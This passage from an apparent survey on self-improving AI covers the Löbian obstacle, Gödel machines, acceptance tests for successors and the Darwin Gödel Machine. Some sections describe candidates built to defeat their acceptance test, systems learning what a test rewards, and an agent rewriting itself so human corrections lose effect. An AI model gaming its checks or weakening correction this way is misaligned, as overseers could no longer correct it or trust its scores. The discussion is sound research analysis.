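An evaluator can apply the definition to a system that redesigns itself by treating each version of the system as an item. The chess player that replaced its utility function and then only guarded it would probably stop being open-ended, because its later versions would be predictable. But a program that kept finding new and instructive ways to lose at chess could remain open-ended indefinitely.

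The definition also only classifies systems as open-ended or not, so it doesn't rank two systems that both qualify. No finite record can prove that novelty will continue, so an evaluator has to choose a period. The answer depends on the observer, too. A series of aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, too difficult for a mouse to learn from, and too familiar to surprise an expert. If a system improves so much that its observer can no longer follow it, it stops being open-ended for that observer, perhaps when it is most capable.

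Hughes and colleagues see the dependence on an observer as a strength, because people mostly want discoveries that people can understand. They also state explicitly that the observer's loss function determines which surprises matter, so anyone can inspect the norm.

Later work has tried to automate the observer. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024), by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, used a model trained on images and text to search simulated worlds, including relatives of the Game of Life, for ones that kept producing images unlike their earlier ones. The resulting score can rank worlds by novelty, but it doesn't measure learnability, and it depends on which differences the model detects.

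### Two proposals from 2026

Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), most of them at the company GaiaLogic, have tried to describe novelty without an observer. Their paper, *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, defines an open-ended intelligent system as one that keeps rebuilding both its own purposes and the language it uses to represent the world.

Hegelich and colleagues start from the idea that a purpose determines which signals count as data. A system that only looks for food ignores signals about the weather, so its performance eventually reaches a ceiling that more computing power can't raise. To go further, it needs a new purpose that makes some previously ignored signal relevant. If the system can only recombine a finite stock of basic purposes, it will run out of new ones. They therefore want the system to extend its language too, and they base this on a result of Kurt Gödel's.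 Any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, contains sentences it can neither prove nor disprove. A successor system can settle one of these by adding an axiom, but it will have undecidable sentences of its own, so it can always be extended further.

Their main theorem is that no fixed program can keep producing novelty from its starting state alone, where novelty means information that nobody could compute from a successor's predecessor. Suppose every successor adds at least 10 bits of such information. After 2,000 successors, describing the whole history takes at least 20,000 bits. But if a 10,000-bit program produced that history without any input, the program and the number of steps would describe it in about 10,022 bits (ignoring small constants), which contradicts the 20,000-bit minimum.

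Hegelich and colleagues list self-modification, in which a system changes its own rules, among the possible ways around the theorem. But if the original program determines those changes, it also determines everything that follows, and the theorem still applies. They accept that a group of fixed programs is itself a fixed program. The new information has to come from outside, such as from other agents or the physical world.

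A program could also choose new axioms by tossing a coin. For each formal system of this kind, it can construct a sentence that the system can't decide, then add either the sentence or its negation as an axiom, depending on the toss. Both choices are consistent. Each successor settles a question its predecessor couldn't, and each toss adds about one bit of information. This would satisfy the paper's requirement that successors settle open questions, and a version of its novelty requirement that averages over time. The coin wouldn't give the system new purposes, which the definition also requires, but these two requirements don't distinguish insight from chance. Hughes and colleagues' observer would distinguish them better, since nobody can learn to predict the tosses.

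The measure of novelty is Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute. The closest practical score is the number of successors available to a system, but that number depends on which rewriting rules the evaluator includes. Some of these successors may also be inconsistent, and Hegelich and colleagues prove that the system has no general way to check this beforehand.

The proposal also relies on a fixed goal. Hegelich and colleagues openly build in a "meta-teleology", an instruction to construct new purposes whenever the old ones are exhausted. If the system can't revise this instruction, it has a permanent highest goal, like Dennis's system that makes paperclips in order to serve humanity. If it can, it may delete the instruction and stop constructing new purposes. Hegelich and colleagues argue that a system needs some criterion before it can evaluate anything. That seems right, but it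 suggests that open-ended intelligence needs a fixed standard somewhere.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, is less ambitious about goals and more concerned with measurement. He defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. In one example, two people both foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls. The other reserves the olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune renting them out. Their predictions were equally good, but the second person benefited more. Chen calls the ability to benefit from predictions *gainability*. It consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how valuable their results would be.

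He proposes testing people and machines in simulated worlds. A laundry robot, for instance, would get weather forecasts and a load of washing. Testers would measure prediction by asking it when to hang the clothes out and bring them in, and gain by checking how wet the clothes were at the end. An evaluator could carry out this test now, unlike the proposal by Hegelich and colleagues. The test ranks two robots if one is better at both prediction and gain. If one predicts better and the other gets the clothes drier, the evaluator has to decide how much each counts.

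Dry clothes are also the owner's goal. Chen acknowledges that judgements of benefit depend on the observer. Someone who thinks that licking a wound helps it heal will call an animal that licks its wounds intelligent, while someone who thinks it causes infection won't. He replies that the everyday concept of intelligence already includes subjective beliefs and desires, so a definition may include them too. He follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in asking whether a definition is more satisfactory than its rivals, not whether it is true. This is a fair defence of having a norm, but it leaves open whose norm to use.

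Chen concludes that today's AI agents can't count as intelligent, either because they can't keep revising their predictions or because they have no benefit of their own to pursue. The first reason is out of date, since GPT-6 Astra could hardly have done so well on ARC-AGI-3 without revising its guesses about the games' rules. The second is harder to assess, because his laundry test measures how dry the clothes are, not whether the robot gains anything.

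In Chen's account, the system itself assigns value to each situation, so the chess player that rewrote its utility function would benefit fully even from correctly predicting that it was about to lose. An evaluator could also use Chen's definition to score the player by its original valuation, but has to choose between the two valuations.

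## Proving that a successor will serve the same goal

Unlike an evaluator, who can observe how a new version performs, a system that is about to replace itself has to apply its standard of success in advance, because the old version won't be there after the handover to reverse the decision. It usually can't simulate its successor in full. If it could work out every move its successor would make, it could make those moves itself and would hardly need a successor. The strictest way to decide is to require a mathematical proof that the successor will do better.

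### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts. One part deals with the world, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program's own initial code, the rewards and costs, the utility function, and whatever the designers know about the environment. The searcher generates pairs, each made up of a rewrite and a candidate proof, until it finds a valid proof of this *target theorem*:

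utility(make this rewrite now) > utility(leave the program as it is)

The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher.

This test is stricter than it looks, because leaving the program as it is means continuing to search. Suppose a rewrite would raise the machine's total reward from 60 to 70, but another minute of searching would turn up one worth 80. Waiting is then worth nearly 80, so the target theorem is false for the rewrite worth 70. Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for an alternative, provided its axioms are consistent. (Strictly, the axioms also have to be true, since a consistent system can prove false statements.)

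The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility. In Schmidhuber's example, a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, and it may be easy to prove that this is worth the time the rewrite takes.

He accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove. This doesn't worry him, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". But in one important case, people can see that a rewrite is safe even though the machine can't prove it.

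### Löb's theorem

Take a formal system T, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. T can express statements about its own proofs, because each proof can serve as a number in a code. Write □φ for the sentence "T has a proof of φ", and T ⊢ φ for the claim, made from outside, that T proves φ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, states the theorem that Löb published in 1955:

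if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ anyway. This is surprising, because anyone who trusts T believes the implication for every φ. But if T proved it for every φ, T would also prove every φ, including false ones.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T has no proof of φ. But T has no proof of φ exactly when the enlarged system is consistent, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent. "φ is false" therefore contradicts T, so T proves φ.

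### Why an agent can't approve its own copy

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) applies this to an agent much like a Gödel machine. The agent has a simple fallback rule, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that tries to suggest something better. Nobody fully trusts the clever component, so the agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof in T that the action is at least as good as the fallback.

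Suppose such an agent plays chess and could replace itself with a copy whose clever component runs faster. The copy would check its proofs in T as well. The agent might argue like this:

1. The copy's code shows that it will always make either the fallback move or a move that T proves to be at least as good.
2. The fallback move is as good as itself.
3. If T proves that a move is at least as good as the fallback, then it is.
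4. So the copy will do at least as well as the fallback rule, and it is safe to adopt.

The agent has to prove all of this in T, but it gets stuck at step 3, which requires □φ → φ for every possible move. Suppose T can prove that a move that throws away the queen is worse than the fallback. Step 3 for that move then amounts to the claim that T doesn't also prove the opposite, and so that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proved step 3 for every move, it would also prove that every move, including this one, is at least as good as the fallback.

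Fallenstein and Soares call this the *Löbian obstacle*, following Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who described it in 2013. The agent can't use this argument to approve even an exact duplicate of itself, so the obstacle doesn't depend on the copy being faster. People who believe T's axioms can accept step 3, so they can approve a copy that the agent can't.

The agent could still prove step 3 for moves it has already proved to be good. But then the copy could only make moves its predecessor had worked out, which defeats the purpose of having a better successor. Demski and Garrabrant call the missing ability *Vingean reflection*, which means that an agent can trust its future self to pursue its goals intelligently even if the agent doesn't predict exactly what that self will do.

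Limiting the length of proofs doesn't help much. For any fixed limit, T can in principle prove step 3 by checking every string of symbols up to that length. If one is a proof of φ, then T proves φ; if none is, the "if" part of step 3 is false. But with 50 symbols and a limit of 1,000, there are about 10^1699 strings to check. A single argument covering all large limits would be subject to a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states. If T proves that the implication holds for every sufficiently large limit k, then for large enough k it has a proof of φ no longer than k. Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of φ may need to be than the proof of the implication.

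Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a Gödel machine can't approve another Gödel machine that uses the same axioms. They also argue that it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is, which it must prove before making the rewrite. This is because it can't rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent. If they are, a machine that waits might later "prove" anything, and might happen to find the best possible policy that way.

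That conclusion seems too strong. Schmidhuber imagines a world in which the machine earns the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, while its initial program starts with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. Each step the machine waits before pressing the lever loses reward that no later policy could recover, even with luck. The machine can prove this without assuming that whatever it proves is true. The problem is serious when switching programs and waiting both involve a lot of further reasoning, as seems to be the case for Schmidhuber's rewrite that doubles the search speed.

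### Running out of trust

An agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₀ be ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and define T₂ from T₁ and T₃ from T₂ in the same way. An agent that reasons in T₃ can now complete step 3 for a successor that reasons in T₂.

| Version | System it reasons in | Successor it can approve |
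|---|---|---|
| Original agent | T₃ | One that uses T₂ |
| First successor | T₂ | One that uses T₁ |
| Second successor | T₁ | One that uses T₀ |
| Third successor | T₀ | None, by this argument |

Three levels of trust therefore allow three generations. Fallenstein and Soares use seven levels and get seven rewrites. They credit this construction to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff but don't find it very satisfying.

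Adding levels only delays running out of them, and perhaps not for long. If every memory update counts as a rewrite, as in Orseau and Ring's framework, an agent that makes 100 updates a second will use up a million levels in less than three hours. Each successor also has less powerful mathematics than its predecessor, even if it is faster and knows more about the world.

### The procrastination paradox

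Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent can go wrong if we remove the obstacle by giving it an axiom that its successors reason correctly. In their example, an agent wants someone to press a certain button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button itself or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves its code and situation unchanged.

The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a sound argument that the button will get pressed even if it waits again. Either way the button gets pressed, so it concludes that waiting now does no harm. It reasons the same way at every later step, with each version trusting the next, so it never presses the button.

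An agent that reasons in ZFC, with no extra axiom, can't prove that its later reasoning will be correct. It therefore can't justify waiting, so it uses its fallback and presses the button at once. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox, which is why they think naive fixes tend to fail. An agent that trusts its successors too little rejects safe rewrites, while one that trusts them too much can justify putting off its task forever. The paradox doesn't depend on the details of formal logic, because any agent that trusts its later reasoning enough can justify waiting.

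Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. Levine describes a program called FairBot, which plays a game in which each side can cooperate or defect, and cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. If there is a proof that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. They can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem they can prove that both cooperate. A proof of cooperation makes the cooperation happen in this game, whereas in the button example the agent doesn't press the button because it is confident that the button will get pressed.

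### A sequence that doesn't run out

Fallenstein and Soares see more promise in a construction that Fallenstein published in 2013, an infinite sequence of sound systems, which prove only true statements. Each system can prove that the next one is right about a certain kind of statement. The agent can always hand over to a successor that uses the next system, so it can keep rewriting itself indefinitely.

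The statement must be that some property holds for every number, and a computer must be able to check the property for each number. "At every time step, the AI has not destroyed the world" qualifies if the environment is computable, because if the statement were false, checking enough steps would show it. "The button will get pressed eventually" doesn't qualify, because however long an observer waits, the agent might still press it later.

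Expected rewards can qualify too, if later steps count for less. Suppose the weights of successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. All the steps after the tenth have a combined weight of only 1/1,024, so a computer can calculate the total to within 1/1,024 by adding up the first ten weighted rewards. If an agent falsely claimed that one action would earn at least as much as another, the computer would eventually find the error by adding more steps.

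Weights of this kind also penalize procrastination. If the agent gets a reward at each step once the button is down, every delay reduces its total reward, so a sound formal system can't prove that waiting is at least as good as pressing now.

This approach avoids both traps, but only for some goals. According to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a related construction works only for goals that split into a separate condition for each time step. An extended version can handle a goal such as "do this eventually, but choose the deadline later", although some goals remain difficult to express. Fallenstein and Soares still consider finding a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

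### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that settles for high probability might not need proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed *probabilistic reflection*, a framework in which a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradicting itself. But Fallenstein and Soares report that the framework is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems. It also needs more computation than any real machine could perform.

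Ordinary probability theory is also limited here because it assumes, as Demski and Garrabrant note, that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such a reasoner would know what a successor will do if it had the successor's code and inputs, but a real agent could have the full code and still be unsure.

*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, allows for this uncertainty. Levine explains it as a stock market in mathematical sentences. Each day the system gives every sentence it is considering a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction reveals which sentences are theorems. The system counts as a logical inductor if no trader who calculates reasonably fast and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

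The definition gives a logical inductor some reason to trust its later beliefs. Suppose it kept pricing sentences at 0.4 when it was easy to predict that their price would be 0.7 a month later. A trader could repeatedly buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one, making a profit without limit. Since the definition rules that out, the inductor's prices must eventually reflect any easily predictable change in advance.

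Trusting later decisions is a separate problem from trusting later beliefs. Demski and colleagues say that logical induction has useful properties for reasoning about oneself but doesn't support the kind of decision theory they want. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, because it has done little reasoning by then, so an agent that followed plans based on those prices would be acting on more or less arbitrary judgements. Size is also a problem. On any given day, the system has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all these prices would be far longer than any of them. The agent therefore has no probability for its own complete state of belief. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that addresses the size problem, but Demski and colleagues only conjecture that a result about trust in later decisions will follow.

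### Agents that have no reason to rewrite themselves

Researchers say an agent's properties *tile* if the agent isn't motivated to change them, so that the properties repeat through time as tiles repeat across a floor. Demski and colleagues use a modest notion of trust, in which an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self given the chance.

An agent can be designed to choose as it would have wanted to commit itself to choosing before it learned its situation. One version chooses its entire policy at once. For every policy that includes rewriting itself, there is another that makes the same outward moves without any rewriting. If utility depends only on those moves, both policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. This assumption fails in Soares's game, where a trading partner reads a robot's code before deciding whether to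 trade, so utility also depends on the code.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything in advance, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust. Another version of the agent chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice. Before the second press, someone erases its memory of the first and tells it that this is the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, it expects 0.8 × $5 = $4 from red and 0.2 × $10 = $2 from green. It may therefore choose red both times. It would have done better to rewrite itself as an agent that chooses its whole policy at once.

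Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this second kind doesn't strictly prefer any rewrite if it faces no coordination problems like this one and some other conditions hold. The agent has to know only what rule it will use to decide later, not what it will do, so the theorem describes a form of Vingean reflection. But the theorem covers only rewrites that change the agent's response to a single observation. It also requires the agent to estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

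Even with these assumptions, the theorem shows only that no rewrite is *strictly* better. As in Hibbard's proof about goal preservation, the agent could still make a rewrite it considers equally good.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an informal follow-up, relaxes the condition about estimates. If the agent's estimate of its later choice is off by at most 0.05, it prefers a rewrite by at most 0.05. The error doesn't grow within the argument, unlike the losses that Tětek and colleagues calculated for agents that rewrite themselves repeatedly. But the agent would stop preferring rewrites altogether only if the error for every rewrite it could make shrank to zero as it learned, and nothing guarantees that. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't fully learn from experience whether a permanent rewrite was good, because some of the consequences always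 lie in the future.

### Does trust need proof?

People trust their colleagues and their own future selves without proving anything about them. A self-improving program could do the same by testing its successor and adopting it if the tests go well. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach. Because a system can't fully certify its successor, the paper requires only approximate trust over a limited period.

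The objection is strongest against claims that rest on undecidability. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that for systems with unrestricted self-modification, no algorithm can always decide whether a property, such as safety, will survive the next rewrite. The paper adds that this doesn't make such systems unsafe. The result also doesn't rule out checking them, since programmers regularly prove useful facts about particular programs, and an agent that chooses its own successor can choose one that is easy to check. Schmidhuber similarly argues that Rice's theorem, an older undecidability result, covers infinite classes of programs, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime.

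The Löbian obstacle is harder to dismiss in this way because it affects even an exact copy, which should be the easiest successor to check. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. But they think it is a natural one for reasoning about code, and expect self-improving systems to use it whenever they need to be very sure of something. A system that rewrites itself often would need to be very sure that each rewrite preserves its goal. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the goal, the goal has only a 37% chance of surviving a million rewrites. For a 99% chance, the risk per rewrite would have to be about one in 100 million.

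In the idealised case, even an agent with perfect logic and unlimited time can't turn the plausible argument "My successor reasons as I do, and I reason correctly" into a proof. An agent that relies on evidence therefore needs some other reason to think its successor's judgement is good, and replacing proofs with probabilities hasn't been enough to provide one.

Still, after postponing the button press 1,000 times, an evidence-based agent would notice from its own record that it tends to postpone. The agent in the paradox never considers its record. So the paradox is a stronger warning about agents that trust their successors only because of how they reason than about agents that also check what their predecessors did.

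A comment under *seeking collaborators*, a post about this research, suggests the compromise of fixing some top level of the learning algorithm while letting everything below it become very powerful. People would then have to judge the fixed level from outside, as they do when they accept the axioms of T. This may be a sensible way to build a system, but the system couldn't redesign itself completely.

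*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes the Gödel machine as a "proof-carrying gate", which makes it the strictest kind of acceptance test.

### Scoring what the agent can't certify

The Löbian obstacle may lower an agent's score, but the score is still defined, because an outside observer doesn't need the agent's proof to measure it. Suppose a chess agent averages 0.6 points per game and could adopt a copy that would average 0.8. The observer records 0.8 if the agent adopts the copy and 0.6 if it refuses because it can't prove that the copy is safe. The observer can find these scores by watching the games or by reasoning in a stronger system than T, without certifying the copy in advance.

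A measure based on expected reward does not score an agent higher for being certain. If a successor has a 90% chance of earning 0.8 and a 10% chance of earning nothing, its expected reward is 0.72. An agent that adopts it therefore scores higher than one that insists on proof and earns less than 0.72 without it. This ranking can change if the agent keeps taking such risks, because the chance of failure accumulates over many rewrites.

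The agent with the button is harder to score, even from outside. An observer who finds the button untouched after a million steps can't call this a failure, because the agent's goal has no deadline and it may still press the button later. The observer needs a deadline, or weights that make later steps count for less. Such weights also let the agent prove that a successor is good enough, so an evaluator who wants both a score and a proof should include them in the goal from the start.

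## Testing a successor on limited evidence

An agent that can't prove its successor is better can still test it, as programmers test a new version of a program before switching to it. An *acceptance test* is an automatic procedure that always finishes and decides whether a proposed successor replaces the current system. It could be a set of exam questions, a second model that reviews the change, or a rule that combines several checks.

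Ideally, the test would be both *sound*, meaning it never accepts a successor that isn't better, and *complete*, meaning it never rejects one that is. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a test that rejects everything is sound and a test that accepts everything is complete.

### A candidate that is good only if rejected

*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that no computable test can be both sound and complete if the candidates can be any program at all. The proof is short. Suppose that a program succeeds if it prints 1 and fails otherwise, and that the present program prints 0. Whatever the acceptance test is, someone can write a candidate that does the following:

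1. Run the acceptance test on the present program and this candidate.
2. If the test accepts the candidate, print 0.
3. If the test rejects the candidate, print 1.

If the test accepts this candidate, the candidate prints 0 and is no better than the present program, so the test isn't sound. If the test rejects it, the candidate prints 1 and would have been an improvement, so the test isn't complete. The candidate needs a copy of its own code to run the test on itself, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

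The same trick works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as different programs can get different scores. For example, a chess program could play well if the test rejects it and badly if the test accepts it.

This is close to Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Once the present program is fixed, "better than the present program" is a property of this kind. The paper acknowledges that its first theorem nearly restates Rice's, but it adds the explicit candidate and a second theorem about a task that looks easier than judging every candidate. In this task, a *searcher* must pick one improvement from a list of proposals, if the list contains any, and it may read the code of the program that writes the list. It can still fail, because the list might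 consist of copies of the present program and one candidate that prints 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise.

Making the test less predictable doesn't help either. Suppose a test uses coin tosses and is wrong at most a third of the time for any candidate. A program could simulate every possible sequence of tosses and choose the more probable answer. That program would always be right, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the test's code makes the bad candidate harder to write, but it still exists, and a system that sees which of its proposals are accepted can learn to predict the test.

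The theorems don't cover human reviewers, because a human isn't a computable procedure of the kind they describe. The paper cites this as a reason to keep some decisions outside the automatic loop. That may be wise, but the theorems give no reason to think that human reviewers would do better.

These worst cases don't show that any particular test is bad. Few evaluators will meet a program that runs the test on itself in order to fail it. A milder problem is common, though: a system learns what the test rewards and supplies that. An evaluator can also settle for one of the two properties. The Gödel machine, for example, requires proof that a change is an improvement, so its test is sound but misses infinitely many real improvements.

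### What a time limit recovers

The impossibility disappears if the evaluator asks only whether a program succeeds within a fixed number of steps, and considers only a fixed number of proposals. A searcher can then run every proposal up to the step limit and pick one that beats the present program. Measured by this time-limited score, it will never pick a non-improvement or miss an available improvement. The self-defeating candidate no longer works because it has to run the searcher inside itself, which takes longer than the step limit, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

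But a guarantee about the time-limited score says little about the score without a limit. *The Self-Improvement Problem* describes a series of updates in which the measured score rises at every step while the true score falls. Here it is with ten tasks and a time limit of one minute:

| Version | Solved within a minute (measured score) | Solved more slowly | Never solved | Solved in total (true score) |
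|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes the system faster at one task but unable to solve another. The test accepts all five updates, and each decision is correct by the test's own measure. This can happen without any candidate being deceptive or even having information about the test. The evaluator can detect the problem by occasionally testing with a longer limit, which would show that version 5 solves half as many tasks as version 0. Nobody knows how fast the true score could fall if the system adapted to the schedule of these longer tests.

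This is a decline only if a slow answer is worth as much as a fast one. A customer who hangs up after a minute would prefer version 5. The two scores reflect different standards of success, and the evaluator should decide which standard to use before the first update.

### Selection by luck

An acceptance test also has a limited number of tasks, so its scores depend partly on luck. Luck matters more when a system proposes many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

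Suppose 20 candidates each take 100 independent tasks, and each has a true success rate of 50%. A candidate's score typically differs from 50% by about 5 points. The expected best score of the 20 is about 59%, and there is a 44% chance that at least one candidate scores 60% or more. If the present system also has a true rate of 50%, adopting the winner would look like a gain of about nine points, but the winner's expected score on 100 new tasks would be 50%, the same as the present system's.

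If the system goes on to try 80 candidates, the expected best score rises to about 62%. A graph of the best score so far would climb from 50% to 59% to 62% even though no candidate was better than the original.

The evaluator can keep the chance of accepting any of the 20 candidates below 5% by raising the required score to 65 correct answers out of 100. But a successor with a true rate of 58%, a real improvement, would then pass only about 9% of the time. This is the conflict between soundness and completeness again, but more data can ease it. With 1,000 tasks, the threshold drops to 54.5%, and the better successor passes about 99% of the time. Giving only the winner a second set of tasks that it hasn't seen requires less testing.

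### Whether the successor can still learn

A successor may do well on the test but be worse at learning afterwards. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when the usual guarantees about learning still hold after an agent modifies itself.

Their answer depends on *capacity*, which they measure by the VC dimension. This is the largest number of examples for which a family of rules can fit every possible set of yes-or-no labels. Rules of the form "yes from this number upwards" have a capacity of 1, because they can fit any single example but not two examples where the smaller number is a yes and the larger one a no. A family with a capacity of 1,000 can fit some set of 1,000 examples even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit to those examples is no evidence of learning.

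Learning theory guarantees that, given enough examples from any source, a rule's error on them will be close to its error on new cases from that source. The number of examples needed grows with capacity. Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if there is a finite limit on the capacity of all the rules the system could reach. A system that keeps adopting bigger models because each fits its data slightly better can end up needing more examples than it has, however many it has.

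The limit has to apply to all reachable rules together. The first version of the paper applied it to each version of the system separately, but the revision, *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, corrects this. Suppose a system holds only one rule at a time and replaces it with every rewrite. A single rule has a capacity of 0, so each version looks harmless to an evaluator who inspects them one at a time. But if the system can reach any rule by rewriting itself, it can fit any data, and its total capacity is infinite.

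Self-modification can also go wrong by making a system smaller. Suppose that, to save money, a system moves to a machine with a fixed amount of memory. It may then be unable to learn even a simple rule like "answer yes to every number at or above this threshold", because the threshold could be too large to store.

#### Two gates

Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance test with two conditions. First, the successor's error on held-out examples must be lower than its predecessor's by a margin of 2ε + τ, where ε allows for sampling error and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. Second, the successor must stay within a capacity limit chosen before looking at those examples. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ.

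This also limits how many changes the test can accept. If the system starts with an error of 50%, the best rule within the capacity limit has an error of 35%, and τ is 1 percentage point, the test can accept at most 15 changes. Reducing the error further requires a higher capacity limit, and therefore more data.

A small margin requires many held-out examples. ε is proportional to √((K + log(1/δ)) / n), where K is the capacity limit, n is the number of held-out examples and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. With K = 31, δ = 0.05 and n = 60, the square root is about 0.75. If the constant in front were 1, the error would have to fall by more than 1.5, which is impossible because the error can't exceed 1. Under the same assumptions, getting ε down to 0.025 would take about 54,000 examples.

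In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues used those values with a constant of 0.1, so a successor had to improve by at least 15 points. A simple classifier with 150 training examples modified itself by adopting polynomials of increasing degree, up to 30. A policy that accepted any increase in capacity as long as the training error didn't rise ended with a test error of 0.409. The policy with two gates stopped after a few changes and ended at 0.350. The researchers had flipped 35% of the labels at random, so no rule could average an error below 0.35, and the gated system did about as well as possible.

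It is less clear that the capacity limit contributed to the result. Polynomials of degree 30 in one variable have a capacity of 31, which was the limit. If the classifier used one variable, the limit would have allowed every polynomial in the experiment, and every rejection would have been due to the margin.

A second experiment kept the family of rules fixed and varied how long the system trained. Stopping early kept the gap between training error and test error small. But a small gap doesn't mean a low error, since a system that has learned nothing does equally badly on the training and test data.

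One objection is that large neural networks often learn well even when theory of this kind offers them no useful guarantee. Wang and colleagues accept this for a single model, but argue that a system which repeatedly expands itself will eventually have no guarantee at all. That is correct, but the system could still learn without one. The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent draws from a fixed source, which won't be true of an agent that influences what data it sees. Finally, it requires the test itself to be protected, so that the system either can't edit the two gates or can edit them only in ways that preserve the capacity limit.

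#### Testing for correction

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that most safety tests certify only how a system behaves now. They want self-modifying systems to remain *teachable*, meaning that after any permitted change they can still learn from new corrections people give them.

They describe a learner that receives both task rewards and human corrections. Suppose it rewrites its update rule so that each correction has a hundredth (an invented figure) of its earlier effect. It will score as well as before on its tasks and keep updating, but a person might need 100 corrections to achieve what one used to. No test of current skill would detect the change. A system with very large capacity might also store each correction as a special case without changing the rest of its behaviour.

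An evaluator can test for this by giving the successor a small batch of corrections and checking whether its behaviour also changes in related cases outside the batch. Wang and colleagues propose such a check. Their evidence is a small study with synthetic data, in which visible skill stayed nearly the same while corrections had less effect, and they don't claim to have validated the idea on systems in use. Still, the check measures something that the Two-Gate rule doesn't, and it would help owners who expect to find mistakes in the system's goal later.

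### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tried self-improvement by testing on a real program. Their system is a coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files, and one of the programs it edits is its own. It starts with a single simple agent and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a parent from an archive of earlier versions. High scorers are more likely to be picked and versions that already have many offspring are less likely, but every version has some chance.
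2. Have the parent read the logs of its own test, propose a new feature and write that feature into its code, which creates a new version.
3. Test the new version on 10 coding tasks, then on more if it does well enough.
4. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, whatever its score, and discard it otherwise.

The fourth step is a very lenient acceptance test. It can be lenient because the new version doesn't replace anything. This system can always go back to an older version, unlike an agent in the models of Tětek and colleagues, which can't reconsider after adopting a bad successor. Twice in the history of the system's best agent, a new version scored lower than its parent, and later versions still built on it.

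Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of problems from real Python projects, and people had removed the unsolvable ones. Polyglot has tasks in several programming languages. After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.0% to 38.0% on Polyglot. The agent had learned, among other things, to edit individual passages instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

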